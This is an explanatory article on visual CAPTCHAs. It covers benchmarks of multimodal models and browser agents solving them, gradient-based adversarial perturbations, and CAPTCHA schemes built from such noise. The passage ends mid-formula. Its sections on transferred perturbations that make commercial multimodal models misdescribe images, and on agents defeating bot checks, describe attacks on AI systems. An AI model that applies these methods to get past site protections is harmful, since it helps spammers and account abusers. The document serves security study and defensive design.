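# Adversarial and animated noise in visual CAPTCHAs

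## What visual CAPTCHAs test, and which machines attempt them

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer generates and grades, and that people should pass and software should fail. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Websites put CAPTCHAs in front of sign-up forms, ticket sales and login pages to stop people from using scripts to repeat the same action thousands of times. In a visual CAPTCHA, the puzzle is a picture or short video, such as warped letters to type, a grid of photographs to sort or a shape to click.

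Software now solves many visual CAPTCHAs, and designers have looked for distortions that hinder machines more than people. One is the adversarial perturbation, a change to an image computed to make a model err while people still read the picture correctly. Another is animated noise, where a single frame can look like random speckle and the answer appears only through movement. It is still unclear whether animated noise stops automated solvers in general or only those that look at a few separate frames. The answer depends on the solver and on what counts as stopping it.

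### Two pass rates and the price of a retry

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) gives the standard definition of a CAPTCHA. One of its examples is a poll that the website Slashdot ran in November 1999 on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own schools, which finished with 21,032 and 21,156 votes respectively, while every other school had fewer than 1,000.

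Their formal version sets two conditions using three parameters. At least a share α of people must pass the test with a probability above β, and any program that passes with a probability above η must yield a solution to some problem that AI researchers agree is hard. In practice, the two numbers to measure are the human pass rate and the solver pass rate, and a useful scheme keeps the first far above the second. The hardness is always provisional. Von Ahn and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that a program cannot pass a test that people pass, because the human brain is, from a mechanistic point of view, a program that passes it.

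They also assume that the attacker knows exactly how the test works, except for the random choices behind each puzzle. A scheme does not count as a CAPTCHA in their sense if it relies on a secret set of pictures or hidden code, or if it works only until someone adapts a solver to it.

If programs pass nearly as often as people do, a site can require several puzzles in a row. A program that passes 10% of the time passes two in a row 1% of the time. People also fail more often this way, since someone who passes 93% of single puzzles passes two in a row only about 86% of the time.

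A program that solves only a few percent of puzzles can still be profitable if each attempt is cheap enough. Suppose it solves 3% of puzzles and each attempt costs a hundredth of a cent in computing. It needs about 33 attempts per success, so each success costs about a third of a cent. If the account behind the puzzle is worth one cent to a spammer, the program makes money. In general, an attack is profitable when its pass rate exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a success, which is 1% in this example.

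Rate limits raise an attacker's costs substantially only when each new session costs money and the solver often fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use in *COGNITION*, a study of multimodal models as CAPTCHA solvers. With p at 3% and three attempts per session, that chance is 8.7%. The limit alone does little, because the attacker can open another session. But the spammer needs between 11 and 12 sessions per success, so if each one requires a fresh internet address at, say, one cent, the cost per success rises from a third of a cent to nearly 12 cents, far more than the account is worth. The same limit is much less effective against a solver that passes 40% of the time. At least one of three attempts then succeeds 78% of the time, and a success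 costs about 1.3 cents.

### Four kinds of machine, and hired people

A dedicated solver is a program built or trained for one CAPTCHA type. Making one takes work and usually a set of example puzzles, and the result may be useless on any other type. Each attempt can then cost almost nothing, however, and the builder can choose whatever measurements suit the puzzle, including those of motion.

A multimodal model is a large language model that also accepts images, and sometimes video. The attacker sends it the picture and the instruction, and it returns an answer as text. The model needs no training for the particular puzzle. If the puzzle is animated, the model may receive only a few sampled frames.

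Such a model becomes a browser agent when it controls a web page through screenshots, clicks and typing. In the test environment for *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the agent takes one action per turn and then receives one new screenshot, so it doesn't see motion that occurs between screenshots.

A code-running agent can also write and run programs on the image or video file. These programs can read every frame and calculate with the pixel values, so the agent does not have to look at the picture in the ordinary way and can, in effect, build a dedicated solver on the spot.

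A result against one of these attackers does not carry over to another, even when both use the same model. *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 CAPTCHA types, tested the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on distorted words. The model solved 2% within two attempts without additional training, but 98.5% after training on that puzzle type.

Wang and colleagues are more optimistic that results for bare models carry over to agents. They argue that tools such as precise mouse control cannot help a model that misperceives the puzzle, so a bare model's score is also an upper limit for an agent using it. That is reasonable for tools that only act, but it fails for tools that do part of the seeing, such as a program that measures the image. They also list Halligan, an engineered solver that plans browser actions around a multimodal model and solved 60.7% of 2,600 test puzzles and 70.6%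 of 3,000 live ones. Those puzzles differed from the ones Wang and colleagues used, and they accept that their results do not cover stronger custom or agentic attackers.

An attacker can also hire people to solve CAPTCHAs instead of using machines. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) described a market that resold both automated solving and real-time human labour. It concluded that a CAPTCHA is more properly regarded as an economic obstacle than a technological one (quoted in Anderson, 2010). One pair of linked services charged clients 70 cents to $1 per thousand puzzles and paid workers 35 cents to $1, according to Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012). Krebs on Security (2012) concluded that CAPTCHAs would stay ineffective against automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. Wang and colleagues, drawing on earlier measurements,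 give a price of roughly 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle, with 80–90% of answers right at the first attempt and solving times from a few seconds to a few tens of seconds.

Perceptual tricks don't stop these services, because the solvers are people with ordinary eyesight. Even a visual CAPTCHA that defeated every machine would raise an attacker's cost only to the price of a human answer, which is a cent or two if those figures hold. That can be enough to deter bulk spam, but it is very little to someone who wants to get into one valuable account.

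### How the older puzzles fell

The search engine AltaVista ran the first practical CAPTCHA, to stop programs from registering web pages. It used slightly distorted characters and only had to defeat the commercial text-recognition software of the time. Yahoo used a distorted-word puzzle from von Ahn's group to protect its free email accounts. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the end of distorted-text CAPTCHAs to convolutional neural networks, which learn to recognise images from examples and came to read warped text more accurately than people.

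Sites then moved to image grids, assuming that machines could not recognise everyday objects across varied scenes. Recognisers trained on very large image collections proved that assumption wrong too. Companies such as Arkose Labs then introduced small logic puzzles, in which the user rotates an object or matches icons. These worked until multimodal models could read the instruction and reason about the picture. Liu and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that asked for a named animal in a grid. Models solved 80–90% of Bingo puzzles, in which the solver swaps two cells to complete a line.

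The trained model that read 98.5% of distorted words in Wu and colleagues' tests solved only 32% of classic random-character puzzles, while people solved 92%. The model used images of 224 by 224 pixels, which may partly explain its lower score.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

In *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025), Luo, Li and colleagues tested browser agents on interactive puzzles. They assembled 225 puzzles of 20 types, leaving out distorted text and plain image classification because simple recognisers already solve both. People solved 93.3%. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, and agents on eight other models scored between 5.0% and 25.0%. These scores are coarse because each agent went through each type only once. More expensive agents did not always score higher. The agent on o1 cost $94.60 and scored 5.0%, while the one on DeepSeek-V3 cost $7.30 and scored 20.0%.

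Wang and colleagues tested multimodal models, without a browser or tools, on 378 puzzles from 18 of those types. They count seven models, two of which are GPT-5.1 at different reasoning settings. They describe the task types as real-world ones, and the types do imitate commercial CAPTCHAs. But designers drew the images or GPT-4o generated them, because Luo and colleagues could not collect proprietary puzzles.

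With prompts tailored to each task, the models averaged a Pass@1 of 43.4%. (Pass@1 is the share of puzzles that a solver gets right at the first attempt.) GPT-5, the strongest, reached 60.7%. Behind the average is a sharp split. On eleven types, among them finding an animal, matching objects and completing a bingo line, the average stayed above 40%, and Wang and colleagues call these types broken. Clicking a specified geometric element came out at around 30%. On the remaining six the average stayed below 20%:

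- Place Dot: put a dot at the end of a car's path
- Click Order: click icons in a given sequence
- Pick Area: click the largest outlined region
- Patch Select: mark every grid patch that contains a given object
- Rotation Match: turn an object to a given direction
- Dice Count: add up the dice in a crowded scene

The 40% threshold makes puzzles look more secure than they are. GPT-5 solved 15% of the Place Dot puzzles, so they count as hard, but at that rate at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 39% of the time.

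GPT-5 was also faster and cheaper on the broken types, where each successful solve took tens of seconds and cost less than 10 cents. On the six hard types, a success cost ten to a hundred times as much. The paper describes the broken types as solvable at "human-like cost", but where the cost is close to 10 cents, hiring a person is still several times cheaper.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why the hard types were hard. GPT-5 often described the right place and then gave the wrong coordinates. In one Place Dot puzzle it recounted the car's route in detail but chose a point more than 700 pixels from the target. In a dice puzzle it answered 92 when the total was 69. Wang and colleagues conclude that exact localisation and counting are harder for these models than recognition. The samples are small, though. Click Order and Patch Select had ten puzzles each and Dice Count had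 eleven, so GPT-5's 10% on Click Order means it solved one puzzle. The score on Rotation Match rose from 0% to 50% when the prompt included two worked examples, and Wang and colleagues dropped it from their list of persistently hard types.

They also rebuilt the animal puzzle so that the solver had to click every visible eye to within 15 pixels. GPT-5's pass rate fell from above 95% to 0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still passed 23.3% of the time. They argue that people would find the new version natural, but they did not test it with people.

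Wu and colleagues trained a dedicated solver for each of their 20 types by fitting separate add-ons to the same seven-billion-parameter model, using more than 180,000 examples in all. On seven types the solver beat people at the first attempt. In picking out vowels, for instance, it scored 97.5% against their 80.5%. A site that used one of those puzzles would turn away a larger share of people than of these solvers. Solvers for some other types scored low even after training. They reached 36% on sliding a block into its gap, 28% on rotating a picture upright, 2.5% on clicking three numbers that add up to a given total, and 1.5% on swapping two misplaced tiles in a nine-tile picture, where people scored 80.5%. Because the model was small and worked from small pictures, its failures are weaker evidence about a puzzle than its successes.

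Their figures also show a case where the retry formula fails. On the rotation puzzle, the trained solver's success rate was 28% on the first attempt and 28.5% within five attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached about 81%. Most likely, the solver got the same picture on each retry and repeated its mistake. If so, a site that gives a new puzzle after every failure helps the attacker.

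By September 2026, machines could solve several of the hard types. Zhang and colleagues reused the 20 types of *Open CaptchaWorld* with new pictures and tested browser agents on 4,000 puzzles. Two people averaged 94.1%, while GPT-5.4 scored 49.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 55.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 69.2%. A nine-billion-parameter model scored 11.4% before the team trained it for the task and 71.7% afterwards. Before training, it failed mostly because it submitted an answer in only about a fifth of its attempts.

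The table compares GPT-5's scores from Wang and colleagues with the best machine score for each CAPTCHA type from Zhang and colleagues. The two studies used different puzzles and interfaces, so the difference between the scores in a row is only a rough guide to progress.

| Puzzle type | GPT-5, bare model | Best browser agent, 2026 | People, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click Order | 10% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
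| Rotation Match | 0% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Place Dot | 15% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Pick Area | 20% | 60.6% | 97.5% |
| Dice Count | 0% | 22.5% | 83.0% |
| Patch Select | 30% | 12.5% | 73.5% |

The two puzzle types that stayed hard for machines also give people trouble, and people failed more than a quarter of the Patch Select puzzles. The best machine's score can be far above the others. GPT-5.4 solved 88.5% of the Place Dot puzzles, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 15.5% and the specially trained agent solved 20.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, so the scores probably understate what machines could do by late 2026.

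None of these types hides its answer in motion, but some of the 27 new types designed by Liu and colleagues do. On their full set, the best browser agent solved 5.9%, while people solved 98.8%.

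## How a small perturbation misleads an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three if the picture is in colour), and returns a label. Write x for the list, scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white, and f(x) for the label. An adversarial example is a second picture x' with

x' = x + δ, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x') ≠ f(x).

The perturbation δ lists the changes to the pixels, ε limits its size, and every pixel of x' must stay between 0 and 1. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest δ that made a network return a chosen wrong label, and for every picture they tried, they found one that was hard to see.

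The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives a Euclidean norm of 1, and so does turning one black pixel white, but the maximum norm is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second. Neither norm measures whether people can still read the picture, which is what a CAPTCHA needs. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* that the change to a CAPTCHA may even be visible, as long as people tolerate it.

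### Why random noise of the same size does little

Szegedy and colleagues compared their perturbations with random noise on small pictures of handwritten digits. For one network with two hidden layers, perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misread every digit. Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel independently by a random amount, caused no errors in that network at a typical size of 0.1 and a 5% error rate at 0.3. With noise of size 1, people could hardly read the digits, but the classifier got 51% of them right.

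*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain the effect of a small perturbation. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It picks one label if the score is positive and another if it is negative. The score is w·x, where w is the list of weights and x is the list of pixel values, so adding a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, an attacker can raise the score most by brightening every pixel with a positive weight by ε and darkening every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes raises the score, so with n pixels and a mean absolute weight of m, it rises by ε × m × n.

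In a picture of 10,000 pixels with a mean absolute weight of 0.01, changing each pixel by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.0001 per pixel on average, but by 1 in total. A score of −0.4 becomes 0.6 and the picture gets the other label, although no pixel's brightness has changed by more than a hundredth of the full range.

If the signs are chosen at random, each pixel still contributes about 0.0001, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of pixels. For 10,000 pixels it is about 100 × 0.0001, or 0.01, which is a hundredth of the coordinated shift. The gap widens with resolution, and at 40,000 pixels the coordinated change moves the score by 4 and the random one by about 0.02.

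Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial perturbations on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large change, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people read the altered ones without difficulty.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the argument to apply, because designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked this by following the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version. The line crossed many regions, each with a different linear rule, and adversarial directions tended to cross more regions than random directions. So the argument is wrong if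 it means that one linear rule holds all the way from x to x'. The arithmetic of coordinated versus random changes is still the best simple explanation for the results with noise.

### Computing the perturbation

A deep network has no single list of weights for the pixels, so the attacker uses the gradient instead. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is high when a network with parameters θ gives the correct label y a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues sets

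δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

In practice this takes four steps:

1. Run the picture through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient at the pixels. Training uses the same procedure, but it adjusts the parameters, whereas here the parameters stay fixed and the picture changes.
3. Brighten each pixel by ε where the gradient is positive and darken it by ε where it is negative.
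4. Cut off any value below 0 or above 1.

With ε at 0.25, this one step made a stronger digit-reading network misclassify 89.4% of pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file was enough to alter the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

The gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of x, so one big step can miss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, take many small ones and recompute the gradient each time:

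xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

L is again the loss, α is the step size and Π is a projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, ε is 8, α is 2 and a pixel starts at 100. If its gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the pixel goes to 106. This method is called projected gradient descent.

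Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended with almost the same loss but very different perturbations, most of them nearly perpendicular to one another. A picture therefore has many perturbations that do about equal damage, and Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no method relying on gradients alone will find much more damaging ones.

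Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which raise the loss for the correct label and succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and lowers the loss for it, which is harder, particularly against an unknown model. An untargeted attack is enough for a CAPTCHA, because the solver fails if it gives any wrong answer.

### Models and image sizes that the designer cannot know

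Computing a gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters. CAPTCHA designers do not have this access to an attacker's solver. They usually compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they do have, and rely on transfer, meaning that the perturbation also succeeds against a different, unseen model.

Szegedy and colleagues were the first to measure how well perturbations transfer between networks. They tested three networks with hidden layers that classified digits. Perturbations computed on one caused error rates of 2% to 20.3% in another, compared with 100% in the network used to compute them. Random noise of a larger size caused less than 1%. Mądry and colleagues found a similar gap in a network that they had trained to resist perturbations. Its accuracy on small photographs was 46% under their strongest white-box attacks, which were computed on the network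 itself, and 64% under transferred ones. A common way to improve transfer is to use several surrogate networks at once and keep only a perturbation that works on all of them.

A browser or a solver may also resize the picture before it reaches the model, and a careful attacker may blur it. If a perturbation alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 from one pixel to the next, halving the picture's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels removes it completely. A perturbation needs coarser patterns to survive this resizing.

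Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, build such changes into the calculation. Instead of fooling the model on one picture, they look for the x' that maximises

E[ log P(y* | t(x')) − λ · d(t(x'), t(x)) ],

where t is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen range, E is the average over those draws and y* is the wrong label they want. The first term rewards a perturbed picture that still gets the wrong label after the transformation. The second penalises visible difference, measured by d, and λ sets how heavily it counts. At each step the program draws some transformations, computes the gradient through each of them, and moves the picture in the average direction.

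They tried it on 1,000 photographs and tested each with 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness change and added noise. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time and the right one 0.9%. The transformations did not include blurring, but the method should cover it, because a blur is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels and its gradient is easy to compute. They also 3D-printed a turtle whose surface pattern made the classifier label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

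These were white-box results, so they show that a perturbation can survive a change to the picture, but not whether it also survives a change of model. Withstanding a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and the designer has to guess the range before the attacker chooses how to alter the picture.

### Patterns that models use and people do not see

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but it does not by itself explain why the same perturbations mislead networks with different designs and training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason. It defines a feature as any number that can be computed from a picture. For pictures x with labels y of +1 or −1, a feature g is useful if y · g(x) is positive on average, meaning that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust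 if that average stays positive even after the worst perturbation allowed. Ears and tails give robust features. But training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, and Ilyas and colleagues claim that ordinary photographs contain many faint patterns that predict it well but that a small perturbation can reverse.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers perturbed each training picture until a normal network took it for another class, then labelled it as that class. For example, a picture that people see as a dog was labelled a cat. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. It scored 63.3% when the researchers had picked the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when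 they had used a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

The lower score, 43.7%, is the more convincing result. Under a fixed rule for relabeling, a network that learned only from what people see in the images would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The network that scored 43.7% must therefore have learned something true about cats from the perturbations.

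If different networks pick up the same faint patterns, a perturbation that reverses those patterns will fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred perturbations. Five designs is a small sample, and the researchers accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. Their explanation gives CAPTCHA designers a reason to expect perturbations to transfer to solvers they have never seen, but it also implies that a solver trained to ignore the faint patterns would be much less affected.

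People may be able to make sense of some of the patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations from several networks for the same picture and found recognisable shapes, such as parts of a frog.

Perturbations also affect people's judgements slightly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 389 participants saw two versions of a photograph, each perturbed to push networks towards a different wrong class. Participants were asked, for example, which version looked more like a cat, and had no time limit. With changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, they chose the version perturbed towards the class in the question 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network not used to compute the perturbations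 chose that version 85.3% of the time.

Larger perturbations affect people more, although people still made few errors in naming single pictures at 16 levels. At 32 levels and with unlimited time, they confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of pictures, compared with 8.9% when the same perturbation was upside down. A CAPTCHA that uses strong perturbations will therefore lose some human users.

Earlier studies disagreed about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial picture. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial cues, and found that it fell to near chance once they controlled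 for such factors. Many of the pictures in these studies were synthetic patterns or had obvious alterations, so the results are weaker evidence about the faint changes that Veerabadran and colleagues tested.

### Transfer to commercial multimodal models

The parameters of commercial multimodal models are secret, so attackers can reach them only by transfer. Most recent attempts use surrogates such as CLIP, an open model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers and gives matching pairs similar numbers. The attacker picks a source picture, say a panda, and a target picture, say a dog, then perturbs the panda, within a maximum-norm limit, until the surrogates' numbers for it are close to those for the dog. The attacker then sends the perturbed picture to the commercial model and asks for a description. The attack succeeds if the description fits the target picture, so the success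 rates are for targeted attacks.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attack averaged 77.1% on ten leading models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Two older methods averaged 36.2% and 44.0% with the same surrogates. The older methods compare pictures only at the surrogate's last layer, while the new attack uses several late layers and favours perturbations that work about equally well on every surrogate. More reasoning by the model did not reliably defend against the attack and could strengthen its effect.

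*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also reports an attack that outperforms earlier transferred attacks on both open and commercial models. The attack program varies the picture's brightness and colour balance during the calculation, much as Athalye and colleagues vary its size and angle. A newer model can be easier to fool than an older one. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a higher success rate on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%).

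These perturbed images can also fool models outside a laboratory set-up. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested some in the ordinary browser interfaces of GPT, Gemini and Claude, and all three described a perturbed image of a panda as a dog. These were selected examples, so they don't establish a success rate.

A site that serves millions of puzzles would want to avoid a long calculation for each picture. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) computed one perturbation per target and added it to pictures not used in the calculation. It reached 61.7% on GPT-4o and 56.7% on Gemini 2.0, both now old models. On pictures that were used in the calculation, it reached 85.5% on GPT-4o. Reusing a perturbation is a weakness in a CAPTCHA, because an attacker who works out the pattern can subtract it.

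Transfer also gets weaker when the attack has to be precise. *ADVEDM* (2025) describes two attacks that change a model's description of particular objects but not of the rest of the scene. Their success rates were about 20% and 30% lower on commercial models than in tests where the attacker knew part of the system. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found direct transfer less effective on commercial models than on open ones, and attributed this to the greater difference between surrogate and target.

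Targeted success rates can understate how well an attack would protect a CAPTCHA. A model that doesn't describe the dog may still fail to describe the panda, and either mistake would stop the solver. Even so, a solver could often get past an attack with a 77% success rate by retrying. If a puzzle were as hard as this description task, and the solver answered correctly whenever the attack missed, the solver would pass 23% of the time, and at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 54% of the time.

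These success rates come from tests in which models described scenes or answered questions about them, not from tests of reading text. An attack can succeed in such tests by shifting the encoder's overall representation of the picture. To make a model misread a distorted word, the perturbation has to change how the model represents individual letters. Jia and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for compressing the whole picture into one summary and losing such local detail. Their own method compares parts of pictures as well as whole pictures, but it also aims to make a model describe the wrong scene, and success rates could be much higher or lower for a row of letters.

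## CAPTCHAs built from adversarial perturbations

An ordinary adversarial attack has succeeded once the picture fools the model it was aimed at. A CAPTCHA designer has to publish the picture without knowing which solver will see it, or what the solver's owner will do to the picture first. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, express the requirement as two conditions:

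d(x, x̃) ≤ ε and F(g(x̃)) ≠ y.

Here x̃ is the published version of the picture x, d measures the visible difference between them, and ε is the largest difference allowed. F is the solver, y is the right answer, and g is any processing applied to the picture before it reaches the solver, such as compression, resizing or deliberate noise removal. The second condition has to hold for every solver and every clean-up step that an attacker is likely to use, and the designer can't revise a picture once a visitor has it.

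For a CAPTCHA, results on unseen models matter more than results with full access to the model, which is the easiest test to pass. Research on attacks, by contrast, treats full access as the informative worst case.

A site also needs a constant supply of new puzzles, since an attacker can store the answer to any puzzle the site reuses. People must still be able to read the new puzzles.

A CAPTCHA designer can add stronger noise than an ordinary attacker because the noise is allowed to be visible, but only a trial with people can show how much noise they will tolerate.

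### DeepCAPTCHA and noise that survives a filter

In *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*, Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2017) set targets for these needs. The noise must fool solvers at least 98.5% of the time, and removing it must take a lot of computation. People must still recognise the picture, with a pass rate above 75% and an average time of at most 15 seconds. The generator should be able to produce many puzzles per second, possibly millions. They posted a first version of the paper in March 2016, little more than two years after Szegedy and colleagues introduced adversarial examples.

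The visitor sees one large, perturbed photograph and a set of small, clean ones, and clicks the small one that shows the same kind of object. Nobody has to type a name, so the puzzle works in any language. The generator makes the large picture as follows:

1. Take a fresh photograph whose class is known, and pick a wrong class at random from the other 999 that the network can recognise.
2. Take small gradient-sign steps towards the wrong class until the network reports it with at least 80% confidence.
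3. Pass the result through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 25 pixels in the block around it, and classify the filtered copy.
4. If the network now gives the right class again, increase the step size and return to step 2. Otherwise, publish the picture and discard the original photograph.

Osadchy and colleagues call the result immutable adversarial noise. They added the median filter to the loop because it had removed most of the noise made by the one-step gradient method. Like the random transformations of Athalye and colleagues, this step lets the generator test the noise against the attacker's clean-up before publishing the picture. None of the seven filters that Osadchy's team tried on the finished pictures, including the median filter, restored more than 0.3% of the correct labels.

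The generator made about one picture per second on a desktop graphics card of the time, far short of millions per second. One card would need nearly twelve days to make a million puzzles.

The gradients came from a network called CNN-F. It and three similar networks each classified 55% to 61% of 1,000 clean photographs correctly, but none exceeded 0.1% on the perturbed versions. The accuracy of an older kind of classifier, a linear model that uses small image patches, fell from 24% to 0.5%.

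Those percentages come from networks choosing among 1,000 labels, so they are not pass rates for the puzzle, where a solver chooses among the small pictures. With twelve pictures, blind guessing succeeds 8.3% of the time. Osadchy and colleagues therefore recommend two puzzles in a row, which cuts the chance of guessing correctly to 0.7%.

The generator also never includes the decoy class among the twelve options. An attacker who knows this can ignore the decoy and choose whichever of the twelve options the network ranks highest. The paper doesn't test this strategy, but it describes one picture of a sheepdog that the network took for a tandem bicycle, with the true class 214 places below the decoy in the network's ranking. If the other eleven options were drawn at random, the strategy would find the right answer for this picture, which may not be typical, about 7% of the time, slightly worse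 than guessing.

To test the puzzle on people, Osadchy and colleagues recruited 472 crowd workers, who each answered ten puzzles with between 8 and 20 options.

| Options | People's success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.2% | 6.0 s |
| 12 | 86.7% | 7.7 s |
| 16 | 80.0% | 8.4 s |
| 20 | 74.4% | 9.7 s |

With two puzzles with twelve options, humans have a pass rate of 75.1%, which just meets the target, and take 15.3 seconds on average, which just misses the time target. The true pass rate may be slightly lower because the team removed 182 of the 4,720 answers, including whole sessions in which a worker got 10% or fewer right. The team assumed that those workers had ignored the instructions or clicked at random.

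DeepCAPTCHA was tested only against image classifiers from the first half of the 2010s, which got about two in five clean photographs wrong. Osadchy and colleagues assumed that only a network trained on a large fixed list of categories could solve the puzzle. A current multimodal model needs no such list, and it can process the large picture and the small ones together and compare them.

### From photographs to text

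Osadchy and colleagues had ruled out black-and-white characters because every clean pixel is either black or white, so an attacker can remove most of the noise by changing each grey pixel to the nearer of the two. But text was still the most widely used kind of CAPTCHA, and Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, looked for perturbations that would work on it.

Shi and colleagues designed their system, aCAPTCHA, to use noise that people will tolerate rather than noise they can't see. They added it to the picture's Fourier transform instead of directly to its pixels. The transform represents the picture as a sum of waves. Slow waves, which change gradually across the picture, carry a character's basic shape, and fast ones carry its edges and fine detail. Changing the strength of one wave alters the whole picture slightly, rather than a single spot as changing a pixel does,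 so they expected this noise to be harder to filter out.

One of their four text methods converts the picture into waves and computes how strongly each wave supports the correct reading. It leaves the low-frequency waves unchanged so that the character keeps its shape, changes the most influential remaining wave and its neighbours, and converts the result back into a picture. It repeats these steps until the solver misreads the character. The other three methods do the same with attacks that search for the smallest effective change under different norms.

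Shi and colleagues tested the methods on strings of four handwritten digits. They trained five solvers on normal strings. Each solved between 83.8% and 96.5% of new normal strings, but at most 0.01% of perturbed ones. This was true whichever of three networks supplied the gradients, so the perturbations transferred almost perfectly to the solvers on this task.

A rate of 0.01% is what a program would score by guessing each of the four digits, since 0.1 to the fourth power is 0.0001. The solvers had not been trained on perturbed digits and had no clean-up step. With a smoothing filter and conversion to pure black and white, the best of them recovered to 38.5%.

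Shi and colleagues report that people found the perturbed puzzles about as usable as normal ones. They also released their code, trained models and data, which meets von Ahn and colleagues' requirement that a CAPTCHA should not depend on secrecy. However, an attacker can use the same code to generate enough labelled examples to train a solver.

### Two letters drawn as one

*Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) combines a crude visible distortion with a computed one. In the first stage, the generator draws the right character and a wrong one in the same place, keeping each pixel of the right character with probability 0.9 and each pixel of the wrong one with probability 0.4. A person therefore sees a solid character with a fainter one behind it. The generator then puts the result on a background picture.

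The second stage adds an adversarial perturbation of at most a tenth of the full brightness range, in ten steps. A perturbation that works only when the letter sits on exactly the right pixels is unlikely to transfer to another network. The generator therefore tries to raise the loss averaged over many small shifts of the picture:

J̃(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y).

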